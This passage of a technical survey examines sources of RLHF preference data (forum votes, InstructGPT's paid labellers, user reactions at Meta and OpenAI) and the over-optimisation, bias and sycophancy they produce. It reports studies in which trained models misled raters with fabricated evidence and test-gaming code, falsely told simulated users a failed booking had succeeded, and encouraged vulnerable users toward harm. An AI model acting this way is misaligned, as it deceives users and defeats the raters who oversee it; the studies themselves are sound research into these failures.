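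The SHP rule does not account for people seeing earlier votes, which may influence their own. Observing that popular comments attract more votes would not prove this influence, since those comments might just be better. Muchnik, Aral and Taylor therefore ran a randomised experiment, published in *Science* in 2013 as *Social influence bias*. They worked with a social news site to cast random votes on thousands of comments, as Smithsonian Magazine's *Science Shows How Reddit Users Are Like Sheep* reported, and tracked the comments' later scores.

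The *Science* paper on social influence bias (Taylor, 2013) found that a planted upvote made positive ratings 32% more likely and raised final scores by 25%. Planted downvotes had no overall long-run effect because some users followed them and others corrected them. The planted votes also led more people to vote, but the paper found little evidence that they attracted a different type of voter. The same groups of users gave a larger share of upvotes, so the planted votes seem to have changed some people's opinions, or at least how they voted.

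Pacific Standard's *The Impressive Power of an Upvote on Reddit* describes a similar experiment on Reddit itself. Maria Glenski and Tim Weninger randomly gave 93,019 new posts an upvote, a downvote or no vote, and found that a single vote had a large effect. Neither experiment was about technical answers, where readers may recognise mistakes more easily, so the effect on Stack Exchange could be quite different in size.

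Herding does limited harm to a reward model if the early votes are random. In the first example of a reward model, 73% of judges chose the working fix, which gave a score difference of 1. If chance reversed a fifth of those labels, 64% of them would favour the working fix, and the difference would shrink to 0.57. The reward model would still rank the fixes correctly. It would need more pairs to learn this ranking reliably, but forums have millions. But more data does not remove a bias that favours the same kind of answer in many threads, such as a preference for confident writing or a tendency for the quickest people to post the most familiar fix.

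The size of a vote lead could, in principle, help separate strong preferences from luck. SHP's documentation recommends pairs in which one comment has at least twice the other's score, and *VPO* (2024) uses the vote counts to set how strongly a model should prefer one answer. In WorldPM, though, large margins had no consistent advantage. Pairs that differed by at least 11 votes scored 85.2% on RewardBench, against 79.9% for pairs that differed by one or two, but the close pairs did better on RM-Bench, scoring 75.2% against 71.1%. One possible reason is that herding and visibility enlarge a lead without making the answer better.

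Votes also come only from the people who choose to vote. *Cura* (He, Gordon and colleagues, 2023) found that the majority vote on Reddit posts matched a selected member's own vote 65.9% of the time. A model that also used the post and which members had voted predicted that member's vote correctly 82% of the time. So even as a measure of opinion, a net score can hide large differences between readers.

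There is also evidence that some votes favour wrong answers. Wang and colleagues ran an existing reward model on forum pairs and separated those it ranked differently from the voters. When they trained a new model only on these disputed pairs, it picked the correct answer on objective tests about 35% of the time, far worse than guessing. They nevertheless regard the pairs as real human preferences and warn that removing them would just train the new model to copy the existing model's preferences.

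### Why Stack Exchange may transfer better than Reddit

One possible reason Stack Exchange votes transfer better is that they contain more information about whether answers work. Askers there often have a practical problem and can try an answer before they accept it. A programmer, for example, can paste in the suggested code and see within a minute whether the error is gone. Most people who vote in a popular Reddit thread do not have the asker's problem. Wang and colleagues did not test whether this difference explains the better transfer, and they credit Stack Exchange's stricter quality control instead.

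Their filtering experiment gives some support to that explanation. Removing the Quora pairs that conflicted with an existing reward model's scores raised accuracy on RewardBench from 69.0% to 85.4%, while the same filter raised the Stack Exchange result only from 84.4% to 84.9%. Quora may have contained more bad pairs. But the filter also brings in the reward model's judgements, so the gain does not come only from cleaner votes.

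Wang and colleagues compared Stack Overflow, where people can run the code, with the mathematics section and with the remaining 170 or more sections combined. At telling correct answers from incorrect ones, Stack Overflow reached 63.0% and the other two groups both reached 62.0%. On RewardBench, Stack Overflow reached 83.3% and the remaining sections reached 85.7%. If trying answers were the main reason, Stack Overflow should transfer better than sections on less testable subjects. The small, inconsistent differences count against that explanation, although readers can also check a mathematical proof without running anything.

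WorldPM also gives the asker's experience very little weight. Acceptance counts as one vote, so an accepted answer with three upvotes ranks below an unaccepted one with five. Under the scoring rule of Askell and colleagues, the two answers would tie and would not form a pair. A more direct test would use threads where the asker accepted one answer and the crowd gave more votes to another. On Stack Overflow, a researcher could run the code from both answers and count how often the asker was right.

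## Paid labellers' comparisons in InstructGPT

Forum votes come from whoever chooses to vote. A developer can also pay people to compare answers and tell them what to look for. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI did this for InstructGPT, a set of models built from GPT-3. Later chat models followed InstructGPT's pattern of imitation, reward modelling and reinforcement learning.

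### How OpenAI collected the comparisons

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork, a freelancing site, and Scale AI, a data-labelling company. It chose them with a test of how well they recognised sensitive content, how often their rankings agreed with the researchers' and how well they answered delicate prompts. The contractors wrote many of the first prompts themselves. Most later prompts came from customers, who had typed them into a web page for trying out OpenAI's models.

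GPT-3 first learned to imitate example answers to about 13,000 prompts. For a second set of 33,000 prompts, contractors ranked four to nine outputs per prompt. Ranking four outputs gives 6 preference pairs and ranking nine gives 36, so the second set contained roughly 200,000 to 1.2 million pairs. WorldPM was trained on 15 million pairs from forums.

OpenAI fitted a reward model with 6 billion parameters to these pairs, using the Bradley-Terry loss. When the researchers first shuffled all the pairs together, the model overfitted in a single pass, because pairs from one ranking repeat the same outputs. Keeping each prompt's pairs together solved this. Since Bradley-Terry scores have no natural zero, the researchers shifted them so that the contractors' own example answers averaged 0. The last stage was reinforcement learning on 31,000 customer prompts, with a KL penalty. For the largest model,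 this stage needed less than 2% of the compute used to pretrain GPT-3.

OpenAI gave its labellers written instructions to judge outputs by whether they were helpful, truthful and harmless. A helpful output followed the user's intention, answered the question the user had meant to ask and did not ramble. In borderline cases, labellers were to choose the output they would rather get from an assistant trying to help them. OpenAI told them to put helpfulness first when labelling the training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations.

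Instructions like these can affect a model's style. When someone asked InstructGPT what happens if you fire a cannonball directly at a pumpkin at high speed, it first replied that there was no way to predict this accurately, then mentioned that the pumpkin might be obliterated. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that it hedged partly because they had told contractors to reward humility about what one knows.

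Two contractors who compared the same pair agreed 72.6% of the time. In a separate group, whose judgements OpenAI did not use for training, they agreed 77.3% of the time. The reward model predicted the choices of contractors it had learned from with 72.4% accuracy, and those of other contractors with 69.6% accuracy. It therefore predicted a contractor's choice about as well as a second contractor would have. A model that always predicted the majority's choice would have been more accurate. It would have been right 84% of the time if all pairs were equally hard and contractors chose independently, because 72.6% agreement would then mean that each contractor sided with the majority that often. To save money, OpenAI had only one contractor label most comparisons, so the training data did not show which choices were unusual.

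### What the contractors could not see

The contractors saw a prompt and several outputs, but not what the user did next. A customer who asked for a sales email might have sent it, rewritten it or given up, and none of this reached the training data. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that the contractors had to infer what users wanted and could not see where an output would appear. The contractors marked about 8% of the prompts in the comparison data as ambiguous.

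At one point, OpenAI also asked the labellers whether an output was potentially harmful. It dropped the question because they had to speculate too much about how people would use the output. An output's usefulness also depends on how people would use it, but OpenAI kept asking the labellers for their overall preferences.

Labellers can judge some outputs without knowing what happens after the user receives them. When a prompt asked, in French, for a short story about a frog that travels back in time to ancient Greece, GPT-3 produced three more writing prompts, while InstructGPT started telling the story. A reader can tell from the text which output was more helpful. Writing and brainstorming made up about 57% of the customer prompts, and much of what matters in such outputs is visible on the page. Only 3.9% of the prompts in the test set asked for advice, which is harder to judge without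 knowing how it turned out.

### What the comparisons achieved

Contractors preferred the outputs of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. When both models had 175 billion parameters, the contractors chose InstructGPT 85% of the time, or 71% when GPT-3's prompt included examples of the desired behaviour. Contractors who had produced no training data had similar preferences, so the models had not simply learned the tastes of one small group. But both groups came from the same two companies and were paid to judge outputs in the same way.

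InstructGPT also improved on some measures other than overall preference. On tasks where the output should use only information from the prompt, such as summaries, it made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. On TruthfulQA, it gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3. The exception was the 1.3-billion-parameter model, which did slightly worse on TruthfulQA than a GPT-3 model of the same size, even though labellers had preferred its outputs to those of a much larger GPT-3 model.

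Nathan Lambert and Roberto Calandra drew a general argument from cases like this in *The Alignment Ceiling* (2023). RLHF involves several objectives: the reward model's accuracy on comparisons, the policy's reward during training, and the finished model's results in later tests or with users. Lambert and Calandra argue that progress on one often does not carry over to the next, though developers tend to assume it does. Like Chaudhari and colleagues, they call such a gap an objective mismatch.

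In two stages of InstructGPT's training, preference ratings improved while another measure got worse. During the imitation stage, the loss on new examples rose after one pass through the data, but preference ratings kept improving with more passes, and OpenAI trained for 16. During reinforcement learning, preference ratings rose while scores fell on several public tests of reading comprehension, common sense and translation. Strengthening the KL penalty did not fully restore the reading scores and lowered the reward considerably. Mixing ordinary next-token training into the reinforcement learning worked better. It reduced the declines on all these tests with little effect on contractors' preferences, although some scores remained below GPT-3's.

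### How over-optimisation grows

Measuring how quickly over-optimisation sets in would require people to judge outputs repeatedly during training, which is expensive. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the people with a model. They treated InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model as the "gold" standard and had it label 100,000 pairs of outputs. They fitted smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to 90,000 of those pairs and kept the rest for testing. They then optimised a policy against a proxy and tracked the policy's gold score.

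One of their two ways of optimising was best-of-n sampling, in which the policy writes n outputs and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. The KL divergence between these picks and the policy's ordinary outputs has an exact formula:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

Gao and colleagues measured the distance from the original policy as d, the square root of this divergence. They found that the average gold score followed

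R(d) = d(α − βd)

where α and β depend on the proxy, and 0 is the average score of the original policy. The αd term is the gain from choosing better outputs, and the βd² term is the loss from exploiting the proxy. The gold score peaks at d = α/2β, where it equals α²/4β. With the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.25, the results are as follows.

| Outputs to choose from (n) | KL | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
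| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 147 | 4.0 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 22,000 | 9.0 | 3.00 | 0.75 |

Choosing from ten samples captures most of the available gain. Choosing from 22,000 gives a worse result, even though the proxy's score is higher. At d = 4, which takes about 24 million samples, the gold score is back to 0, the same as with no selection.

Gao and colleagues chose the formula using results up to n = 1,000. They then ran best-of-n up to n = 60,000, and the formula correctly predicted the results. This makes it much more convincing than if it had only fitted existing data.

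With reinforcement learning, their other method, the gold score followed R(d) = d(α − β log d), which peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1). Reinforcement learning moved the policy much further from its starting point for the same gain, so a given KL divergence does not mean the same amount of optimisation under both methods. When they plotted the gold score against the proxy score, the two methods looked more alike, and reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak.

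Random error in the proxy can't explain why the gold score falls. Suppose the proxy's score is the gold score plus independent noise of equal variance, and both are normally distributed. Outputs that the proxy scores 2 points above average will then be 1 point above average on the gold score, on average, and those it scores 4 points above will be 2 points above. The proxy overstates the gain by a factor of two, but more selection still raises the gold score. Gao and colleagues think the gold score falls mainly because optimisation leads to outputs unlike any in the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the proxy may keep rewarding length well after extra words have stopped helping.

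Larger proxies and more comparisons gave higher gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were barely better than guessing. A larger policy gained less from optimisation because it started out better, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence as a smaller one's. The KL penalty stopped the policy from moving as far but didn't raise the gold score at any given distance, so stopping training early would have given the same benefit. Gao and colleagues warn that this finding may depend on their training settings.

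They also calculated what would happen if a developer covered the same distance in k stages and trained a new reward model on fresh comparisons before each one. If α and β stay the same, the final gold score for reinforcement learning rises by βd log k. They did not test this prediction experimentally.

Similar curves appear without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that train the policy directly on preference pairs, using GPT-4's judgements as the gold standard. It found that the formula for reinforcement learning also fitted these methods well. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) objects that earlier work often takes the proxy as given, and treats the amount of preference data and the distance the policy may move as separate budgets.

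The gold model in Gao and colleagues' experiment was itself trained to imitate InstructGPT's contractors, so the curves show what a developer loses when a proxy departs from the contractors' opinions. The curves leave out any further loss from differences between those opinions and what users need, and Gao and colleagues name this as the main limitation of their work.

### When approval and correctness part

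Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) studied that second gap in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*. One group of crowdworkers rated 900 outputs from 1 to 5 by whatever standards they liked, and another group checked the same outputs for ten kinds of error. Refusing to answer lowered the overall rating most. Factual errors and misstatements of the prompt's content lowered it much less, so a single score can hide the mistakes that matter most to someone who acts on the text.

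The researchers next told language models to answer either cautiously or with authority and had crowdworkers check 1,500 of the outputs. They carefully checked 300 themselves to estimate the true error rates. Crowdworkers missed some factual errors, and they missed more in assertive answers. They reported more factual errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones, although the researchers found fewer. Across all the outputs, assertiveness and overall quality ratings had a correlation of 0.68. Good answers may deserve a confident tone, which could explain the correlation, but the missed errors show that tone also misled people.

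A policy that learns from such ratings might become more assertive without becoming more accurate. Hosking and colleagues found what they call preliminary evidence of this in Llama 2 13B Chat, a model trained with RLHF, which sounded more assertive than the other models at the same quality rating. However, the models also differed in many other ways.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of training more directly by comparing models before and after it. In one task, a model answered a two-choice question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice, and raters had three minutes to decide whether the answer was right. In the other, the model wrote a program, and raters had ten minutes to judge it and could run their own tests. The raters were experienced readers and programmers who earned more for correct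 decisions.

The researchers used three rewards. The change in approval below is in percentage points, and the last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and reward | Approval | Raters' error rate | Wrong outputs approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, with a reward model from Chatbot Arena choices | +9.4 | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Reading, with a reward model from judgements made without a time limit | +6.0 | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
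| Programming, with a reward for passing the two simplest tests | +14.3 | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

The models' actual accuracy barely changed. On the reading task, the trained models made up more convincing evidence and stopped contradicting themselves when they defended a wrong answer. On the programming task, they wrote tangled code that passed the few tests raters tried but failed others. The reward encouraged this because it went to any program that passed two simple tests. Wen and colleagues had no large set of human judgements to learn from, so they chose this rule to imitate raters, who wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program.

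These findings are disputed. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll review the original code and experiments and report major bugs that made the training unrealistic and especially prone to reward hacking. When they corrected one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the original claims. They do not question the general point that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people.

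If the critics are right, the experiments are weak evidence about what ordinary RLHF does to a model, but they would still be evidence about raters. A reward model learns to predict raters' approval, and experienced programmers approved nearly half of the wrong programs they saw from the trained model, even though they had ten minutes and could run the code.

### Biases in current reward models

Reward models have improved since 2022, but recent ones still have some of the biases that researchers found in raters. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models, including the leader on a public benchmark. For school mathematics problems, the researchers compared a wrong answer of about 184 words with a correct one of 171 words and with the same correct answer padded to 477 words. An unbiased model would prefer the correct answer equally often whether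 or not it was padded. The oldest of the five favoured the padded version. Several newer ones, whose developers had selected training data to remove the preference for length, had the opposite bias and sometimes ranked a short wrong answer above a long correct one.

All five also preferred confident answers. When Fein and colleagues began the correct answer with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think", accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%. Every model preferred the answer that expressed no doubt even when both answers were wrong. InstructGPT's evasive reply about the pumpkin suggests that different instructions can lead a model to hedge instead.

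The reward models were also prone to sycophancy. When a user suggested a wrong answer to a question that a reward model could otherwise judge correctly, it favoured that answer 24% to 63% of the time. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) found that, on roughly 30–40% of prompts, public reward models scored responses that agreed with a mistaken user higher on average than responses that corrected the user.

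All five reward models' scores were also biased by style, correlating weakly with how typical a text was of particular language models. The correlation was about 0.1 on average, but between 0.2 and 0.4 for some. Many preference datasets contain outputs from the same families of models, so a reward model may learn to favour phrasing just because it is familiar.

Fein and colleagues removed some of these biases without retraining. They averaged a reward model's internal activations over wordy correct answers, subtracted the average over concise correct ones, and used the difference as the direction that represents length. They then removed the part of each activation along this direction before the model computed its score. In the oldest model, the correlation between length and reward fell from 0.61 to 0.07. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2, a general test, fell from 70.1% to 69.3%. When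 the models chose the best of 64 answers to mathematics problems, the correction raised the share of correct choices from 62.1% to 62.8%.

The same method failed on sycophancy because it also reduced agreement with users who were right. Fein and colleagues mostly used questions with known answers and did not examine whether a policy learns the biases from a reward model.

Correcting one bias may also strengthen another. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites work in which a policy trained to exploit only a reward model's bias toward length also became more sycophantic, and one trained to exploit only its bias toward sycophancy also gave longer answers. It adds that part of the link between length and reward is legitimate, since longer answers often contain more information. Removing the link entirely will therefore penalise some answers for being thorough. In the experiments on direct alignment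 algorithms, correcting for length did not fix over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

### Paid comparisons in 2026

Developers still buy comparisons. In *Preference Data*, a chapter of his book on RLHF, Lambert describes a fairly small contract as costing about $500,000, with weekly deliveries over six weeks. Developers discard much of the early data while they and the supplier refine the instructions. They use the comparisons to train reward models, or to tune a policy directly, for qualities that no automatic check can score. Comparisons also help them decide which of two models is better. Developers now ask users of their products for comparisons too.

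Lambert stresses that the outputs should come from the model in training or a closely related one, because each model's outputs have their own patterns, which the reward model has to detect. This advice is the practical version of Gao and colleagues' calculation about fresh comparisons. Llama 2's developers collected their comparisons in 14 stages. Many new teams avoid the expense of paid labellers by having a language model make the comparisons. The largest developers use both human and model comparisons, in proportions they do not publish. They also pay people to write prompts and to work on tasks at the limit of what models can do.

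Lambert also asks whether the person who writes a prompt should be the one to judge the outputs. That person knows what the prompt was for, while InstructGPT's contractors had to guess. But people may reward a model for agreeing with them, which a stranger has less reason to do.

There is little evidence for remedies. Hosking and colleagues checked carefully and found factual errors that crowdworkers had missed, which suggests that more expert raters would help. However, the researchers knew what they were looking for, and they did not train a model on their labels to see whether it became more accurate.

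These studies also do not show how much a longer review would help, because Wen and colleagues did not vary their time limits. In their second reading experiment, the reward model had learned from people who judged without a time limit, yet approval still rose while accuracy did not. People who rated the trained model's programs spent slightly longer than those who rated the original model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and made more mistakes. Both results come from the disputed experiments.

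Another option is to give raters a critique written by a language model, which can point to the line where a program fails. Wen and colleagues note that most studies of such assistance have not tested it on subtle, misleading errors, though they cite a 2022 study by Saunders and colleagues as an exception. A critique could also be persuasive but wrong. People could instead rate outputs only after seeing the consequences.

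In Wen and colleagues' experiments, the most helpful change was to reward the model for correct answers and for programs that passed all the tests, rather than for approval. The model's accuracy improved, and its remaining errors misled raters far less often.

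## Chat users' reactions at Meta and OpenAI

Unlike paid labellers, people who chat with a model know what they wanted from it, and many chat products let them react to an answer with a thumb or an emoji. These reactions cost the developer almost nothing, and Meta and OpenAI have both used them as rewards. Meta's chatbot became more cheerful but said goodbye too often, and OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update within days because it flattered people.

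### Why Meta chose hearts

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta trained versions of its Meta AI chatbot on heart emojis, called Love Reactions, which users leave by holding a finger on a message. The researchers wanted a signal that was plentiful, clearly positive or negative, and related to long-term satisfaction. They compared hearts, thumbs up and thumbs down by checking whether new users were still active 8 to 14 days after their first day. After adjusting for how many prompts and image requests people made on that first day, they found that hearts had the strongest positive association with staying active, thumbs up had a weaker one, and thumbs down had a negative one.

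Hearts and retention are only correlated. Someone who enjoys talking to chatbots may both leave hearts and come back, whatever the answers are like. To find out whether answers that earn hearts make people stay, Meta would have to change the answers and count who returns. It changed them in a live test, but in the published results Meta reported hearts but not retention.

### Training on a rare reaction

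Only about 0.1% of the chatbot's messages get a heart, so a random million would contain about 1,000. Han and colleagues built a training set of a million examples in which 10% had one. Each example held up to ten turns of conversation, the latest prompt, the answer, and a label s, which was 1 if the answer got a heart and 0 if it did not. They then trained a classifier, based on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, to estimate the probability p of a heart. Its loss for one example was

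−[s · log p + (1 − s) · log(1 − p)]

If the classifier predicts a 20% chance that an answer will get a heart, the loss is 1.61 when it gets one and 0.22 when it does not. Users react to one message at a time, so hearts don't provide the preference pairs that a Bradley-Terry loss needs. In a separate test on public comparison data, the researchers split the pairs into single labelled answers and trained on those. Accuracy at choosing the preferred answer fell by only about 3%.

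Hearts were a hundred times more common in the training set than in real use, so the classifier's probabilities are too high. It can still rank answers, though. Given one later message with a heart and one without, it scored the one with the heart higher 85% of the time.

Users tended to give hearts to encouraging messages, pleasant endings to a conversation, and factual answers they took to be correct. The classifier learned the tone but was poor at telling true answers from false ones. It also sometimes gave low scores to justified refusals, which few users give hearts. Filtering the training data barely helped, so the researchers relied on a separate safety reward to correct for this.

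They then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. The reward for all three gave a weight of 0.7 to helpfulness, as scored by a reward model fitted to annotators' comparisons, and 0.3 to safety. The weight on hearts was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. Each model wrote four answers to each prompt and was trained on the best one, with a KL penalty.

### The live test

Before training on the classifier's score, Han and colleagues checked it against ten earlier versions of the chatbot. They averaged the score over 10,000 fixed prompts and compared it with the change in hearts when Meta had tested each version on users. The correlation was 0.95, but with only ten versions it is quite uncertain, with a standard 95% confidence interval from about 0.80 to 0.99. The researchers suggest using the score to block releases that would lower satisfaction, alongside other checks, because on its own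 it mainly captures a positive tone.

None of those ten versions had been trained directly on hearts. As the experiments on over-optimisation showed, a score can predict well until a model is trained to maximise it. Meta therefore randomly assigned users to the three new versions, each of which answered at least a million prompts.

| Weight on hearts | Hearts per million prompts | Classifier's mean score | Helpfulness score | Safety violations | Answers with "bye" |
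|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 1,000 | 0.0221 | 1.53 | 11.4% | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | about 1,097 | 0.0260 | 1.46 | 12.8% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | about 1,280 | 0.0293 | 1.28 | 12.7% | 2.8% |

Hearts rose by 9.7% with the smaller weight and 28% with the larger one. The classifier's scores had risen by 18% and 33%, so it predicted the direction correctly but overstated the gains. The 95% interval for the smaller gain runs from 0.7% to 18.7%, and is probably too narrow because the calculation treats every prompt as independent. Meta assigned users, not prompts, to the versions, and one user can leave many hearts.

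Han and colleagues report that helpfulness fell by 4% and 16%. These percentages mean little because a Bradley-Terry score has no natural zero, but the difference between two scores is easier to interpret. If the published scores are on the original scale, a fall of 0.25 means annotators would prefer the original model's answer to the heart-trained model's about 56% of the time. That loss is modest on average, though it could be much larger on some prompts.

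The most visible change was in tone. Answers became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, while their length hardly changed. Hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat, where people may want a warm reply, so the extra hearts could reflect some real benefit.

Rewarding the model for hearts also led it to overuse goodbyes such as "Bye! Sending Love!" and to ask about half as many follow-up questions. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get a heart, because people tend to leave one when they finish a pleasant conversation. The model learned to repeat the goodbyes, although saying goodbye does not make a conversation pleasant. When one user typed gibberish several times, the version with the most weight on hearts said goodbye every time. Han and colleagues saw no such repetition in the version with the smaller weight,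 and they found that trying several weights was an effective way to limit the problem.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025) describes a more serious failure with an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. The company started releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday it was clear that the model was flattering people, validating their doubts, fuelling their anger and urging impulsive actions. Late that night, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the instructions that a model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

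OpenAI says the update added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from ChatGPT, along with changes meant to make better use of memory and fresher data. Tests on fixed sets of prompts generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the model in A/B tests seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but they were mostly concerned about tone and style. Nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy, and no test in the release process measured it. OpenAI had to weigh the testers' impressions against the good results, and it launched the model.

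OpenAI is more tentative about the cause. In what it calls an early assessment, it says that each change had looked beneficial alone but that together they may have made the model more sycophantic. It believes the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the thumbs data probably added to the increase. It had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect.

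A small example shows how changes that pass separate tests could fail together. Suppose the main reward favours an honest answer over a flattering one by 1 point, while the thumbs signal and a second change each favour the flattering one by 0.6. Suppose also that the starting model gives the two answers equally often and that β, the strength of the KL penalty, is 0.1. The trained model then gives the honest answer 98% of the time with either change alone, but 12% of the time with both.

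OpenAI did not publish figures or a comparison with a model trained without the thumbs signal, so its account does not show how much the signal contributed. Meta's three versions differed only in the weight given to heart reactions, so they are better evidence of how user reactions affect a model, although the effects were milder.

Another weakness of OpenAI's A/B tests was that one of their measures, thumbs up and down, was also the new reward. A model that has learned to earn thumbs up will do well on that measure whether or not its answers have improved.

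OpenAI's earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and was revising how it collected feedback so that long-term satisfaction would count heavily. By 2 May OpenAI had restored the old version and was adding tests for sycophancy to its release process. It had not yet made the other changes it described. It said it would treat problems of personality, reliability and deception as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests looked good. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing, invite some users to try models before release, and announce even small updates with their known limitations.

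### How people rate flattery

A flattering answer may deserve a thumbs up if it also helps. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, tested this with advice about personal conflicts. They first gave 11 models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The community had judged all of these posters to be in the wrong, but on average the models said the poster was not at fault in 51% of cases.

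In one experiment, 804 people each read about a conflict and then read an answer that either affirmed the person's behaviour or agreed with the community that it was wrong. In another, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a flattering or a non-flattering model for eight rounds. The table shows how the flattering version changed average ratings.

| Measure | Written conflicts | Participants' own conflicts |
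|---|---|---|
| Belief that one was in the right | +62% | +25% |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −28% | −10% |
| Quality of the answers | +9% | +9% |

Participants also trusted the flattering model more and were more willing to use it again. If Meta or OpenAI had collected these ratings, both the immediate reaction and the intention to return would have favoured it. Retention, which Han and colleagues name as a possible future reward, might therefore favour flattery too.

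Cheng and colleagues' experiments show that flattery changed how people saw a dispute and led them to rate the advice more highly. The researchers measured what people intended to do straight after the conversation, but not whether anyone apologised or whether an apology would have helped. Some participants in the live study may also have been right about their own conflicts.

### How training enlarges a small bias

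*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, by Itai Shapira, Gerdus Benadè and Ariel Procaccia, works out how a preference for agreement among raters affects a trained model. It cites a study in which Sharma and colleagues found that people were more likely to prefer answers matching the user's beliefs, even after the researchers controlled for truthfulness and other qualities. The mathematics starts from the reweighting formula for the best policy. For a prompt in which the user has a false belief, it gives

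new odds of agreeing = old odds × (average of exp(r/β) over agreeing answers) / (average of exp(r/β) over correcting answers)

Suppose someone asks how to do the popular fan fix and says they are sure it will work. The starting model agrees 30% of the time and otherwise corrects them. Raters prefer the agreeing answer to the correction 55% of the time, which gives it a reward advantage of only 0.2. Training at β = 1 raises agreement from 30% to 34%. At β = 0.1 agreement rises to 76%, and at β = 0.05 it rises to 96%, so the model hardly ever corrects the user even though the raters were almost evenly divided.

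If the starting model agreed only 1% of the time, training at β = 0.1 would raise this to 7%. A model that already gives the right answer a high probability therefore has some protection.

Training may not favour agreement even when most comparisons are biased towards it. Suppose agreement wins 55% of the time against each of nine corrections but only 5% of the time against a tenth, which is exceptionally clear. The reward gap depends on the average log-odds, which here slightly favour correction. With weak optimisation, the model would become less sycophantic. With strong optimisation, the few highest-scoring answers matter most, and the effect can reverse.

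Shapira and colleagues tested the prediction by scoring, for each question, 64 answers that agreed with a mistaken user and 64 that corrected the user. On prompts where the reward model gave the agreeing answers a higher average score, best-of-n sampling increased sycophancy as n grew. On the other prompts, it reduced sycophancy. An RLHF-trained model was more sycophantic overall than the version it started from.

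Like Lambert, they suspect that people are more likely to reward agreement when they rate answers to their own prompts. If they are right, this applies to every chat user who presses a feedback button. Paid labellers also have shared biases. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) points out that shared working conditions may bias many raters in the same direction, so checking whether they agree would not reveal the problem.

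One remedy is to subtract a penalty from the reward of any answer that endorses a false belief. In the fan example, a penalty of 0.2 would return agreement to 30%, its level before training. Shapira and colleagues prove that the right penalty prevents agreement from increasing while changing the trained policy as little as possible, but they did not train a model with it. The penalty also requires a detector for false beliefs and agreement with them. A policy may learn to exploit the detector's mistakes, for example by agreeing through selective emphasis.

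### Training against simulated users

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) took training on thumbs ratings much further than Meta did. Other language models played the users and rated the answers. In each round, the researchers trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on conversations with especially good or bad ratings, then collected new conversations from the updated model.

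In one task, the model tried to book a flight or other ticket, but the booking tool returned an error that the user could not see. Simulated users tended to give poor ratings when the model mentioned the error. The model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to talk users out of the trip by questioning whether they wanted to go. This is the clearest case of users reacting well to an answer that isn't useful, because a user who is told the booking succeeded is pleased at first and finds out only on arrival that they have no ticket.

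In another task, simulated users talked about temptations such as drug use or theft. When only 2% of them rewarded the model for encouraging them, it learned to encourage those users and give the others appropriate advice. An A/B test that averages over all users could easily miss this. However, the researchers had made the vulnerable users easy to identify, with background descriptions implying that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The experiment shows that a model can learn to identify such users when the text contains clues, but not how many real users would reward this behaviour.

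Adding safety examples to the training data reduced the harmful behaviour only slightly, though it improved the model's scores on safety tests. Using another language model to remove bad conversations worked somewhat better, but it sometimes led to subtler manipulation. Williams and colleagues also found that their manipulative models often scored no worse than the original on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity. The sycophancy tests OpenAI promised may therefore miss some failures of this type.

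### Correcting for missing reactions

Most people who like an answer do nothing, and how many bother to react depends on the type of answer. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, write this as

observed reaction = liked the answer × bothered to react

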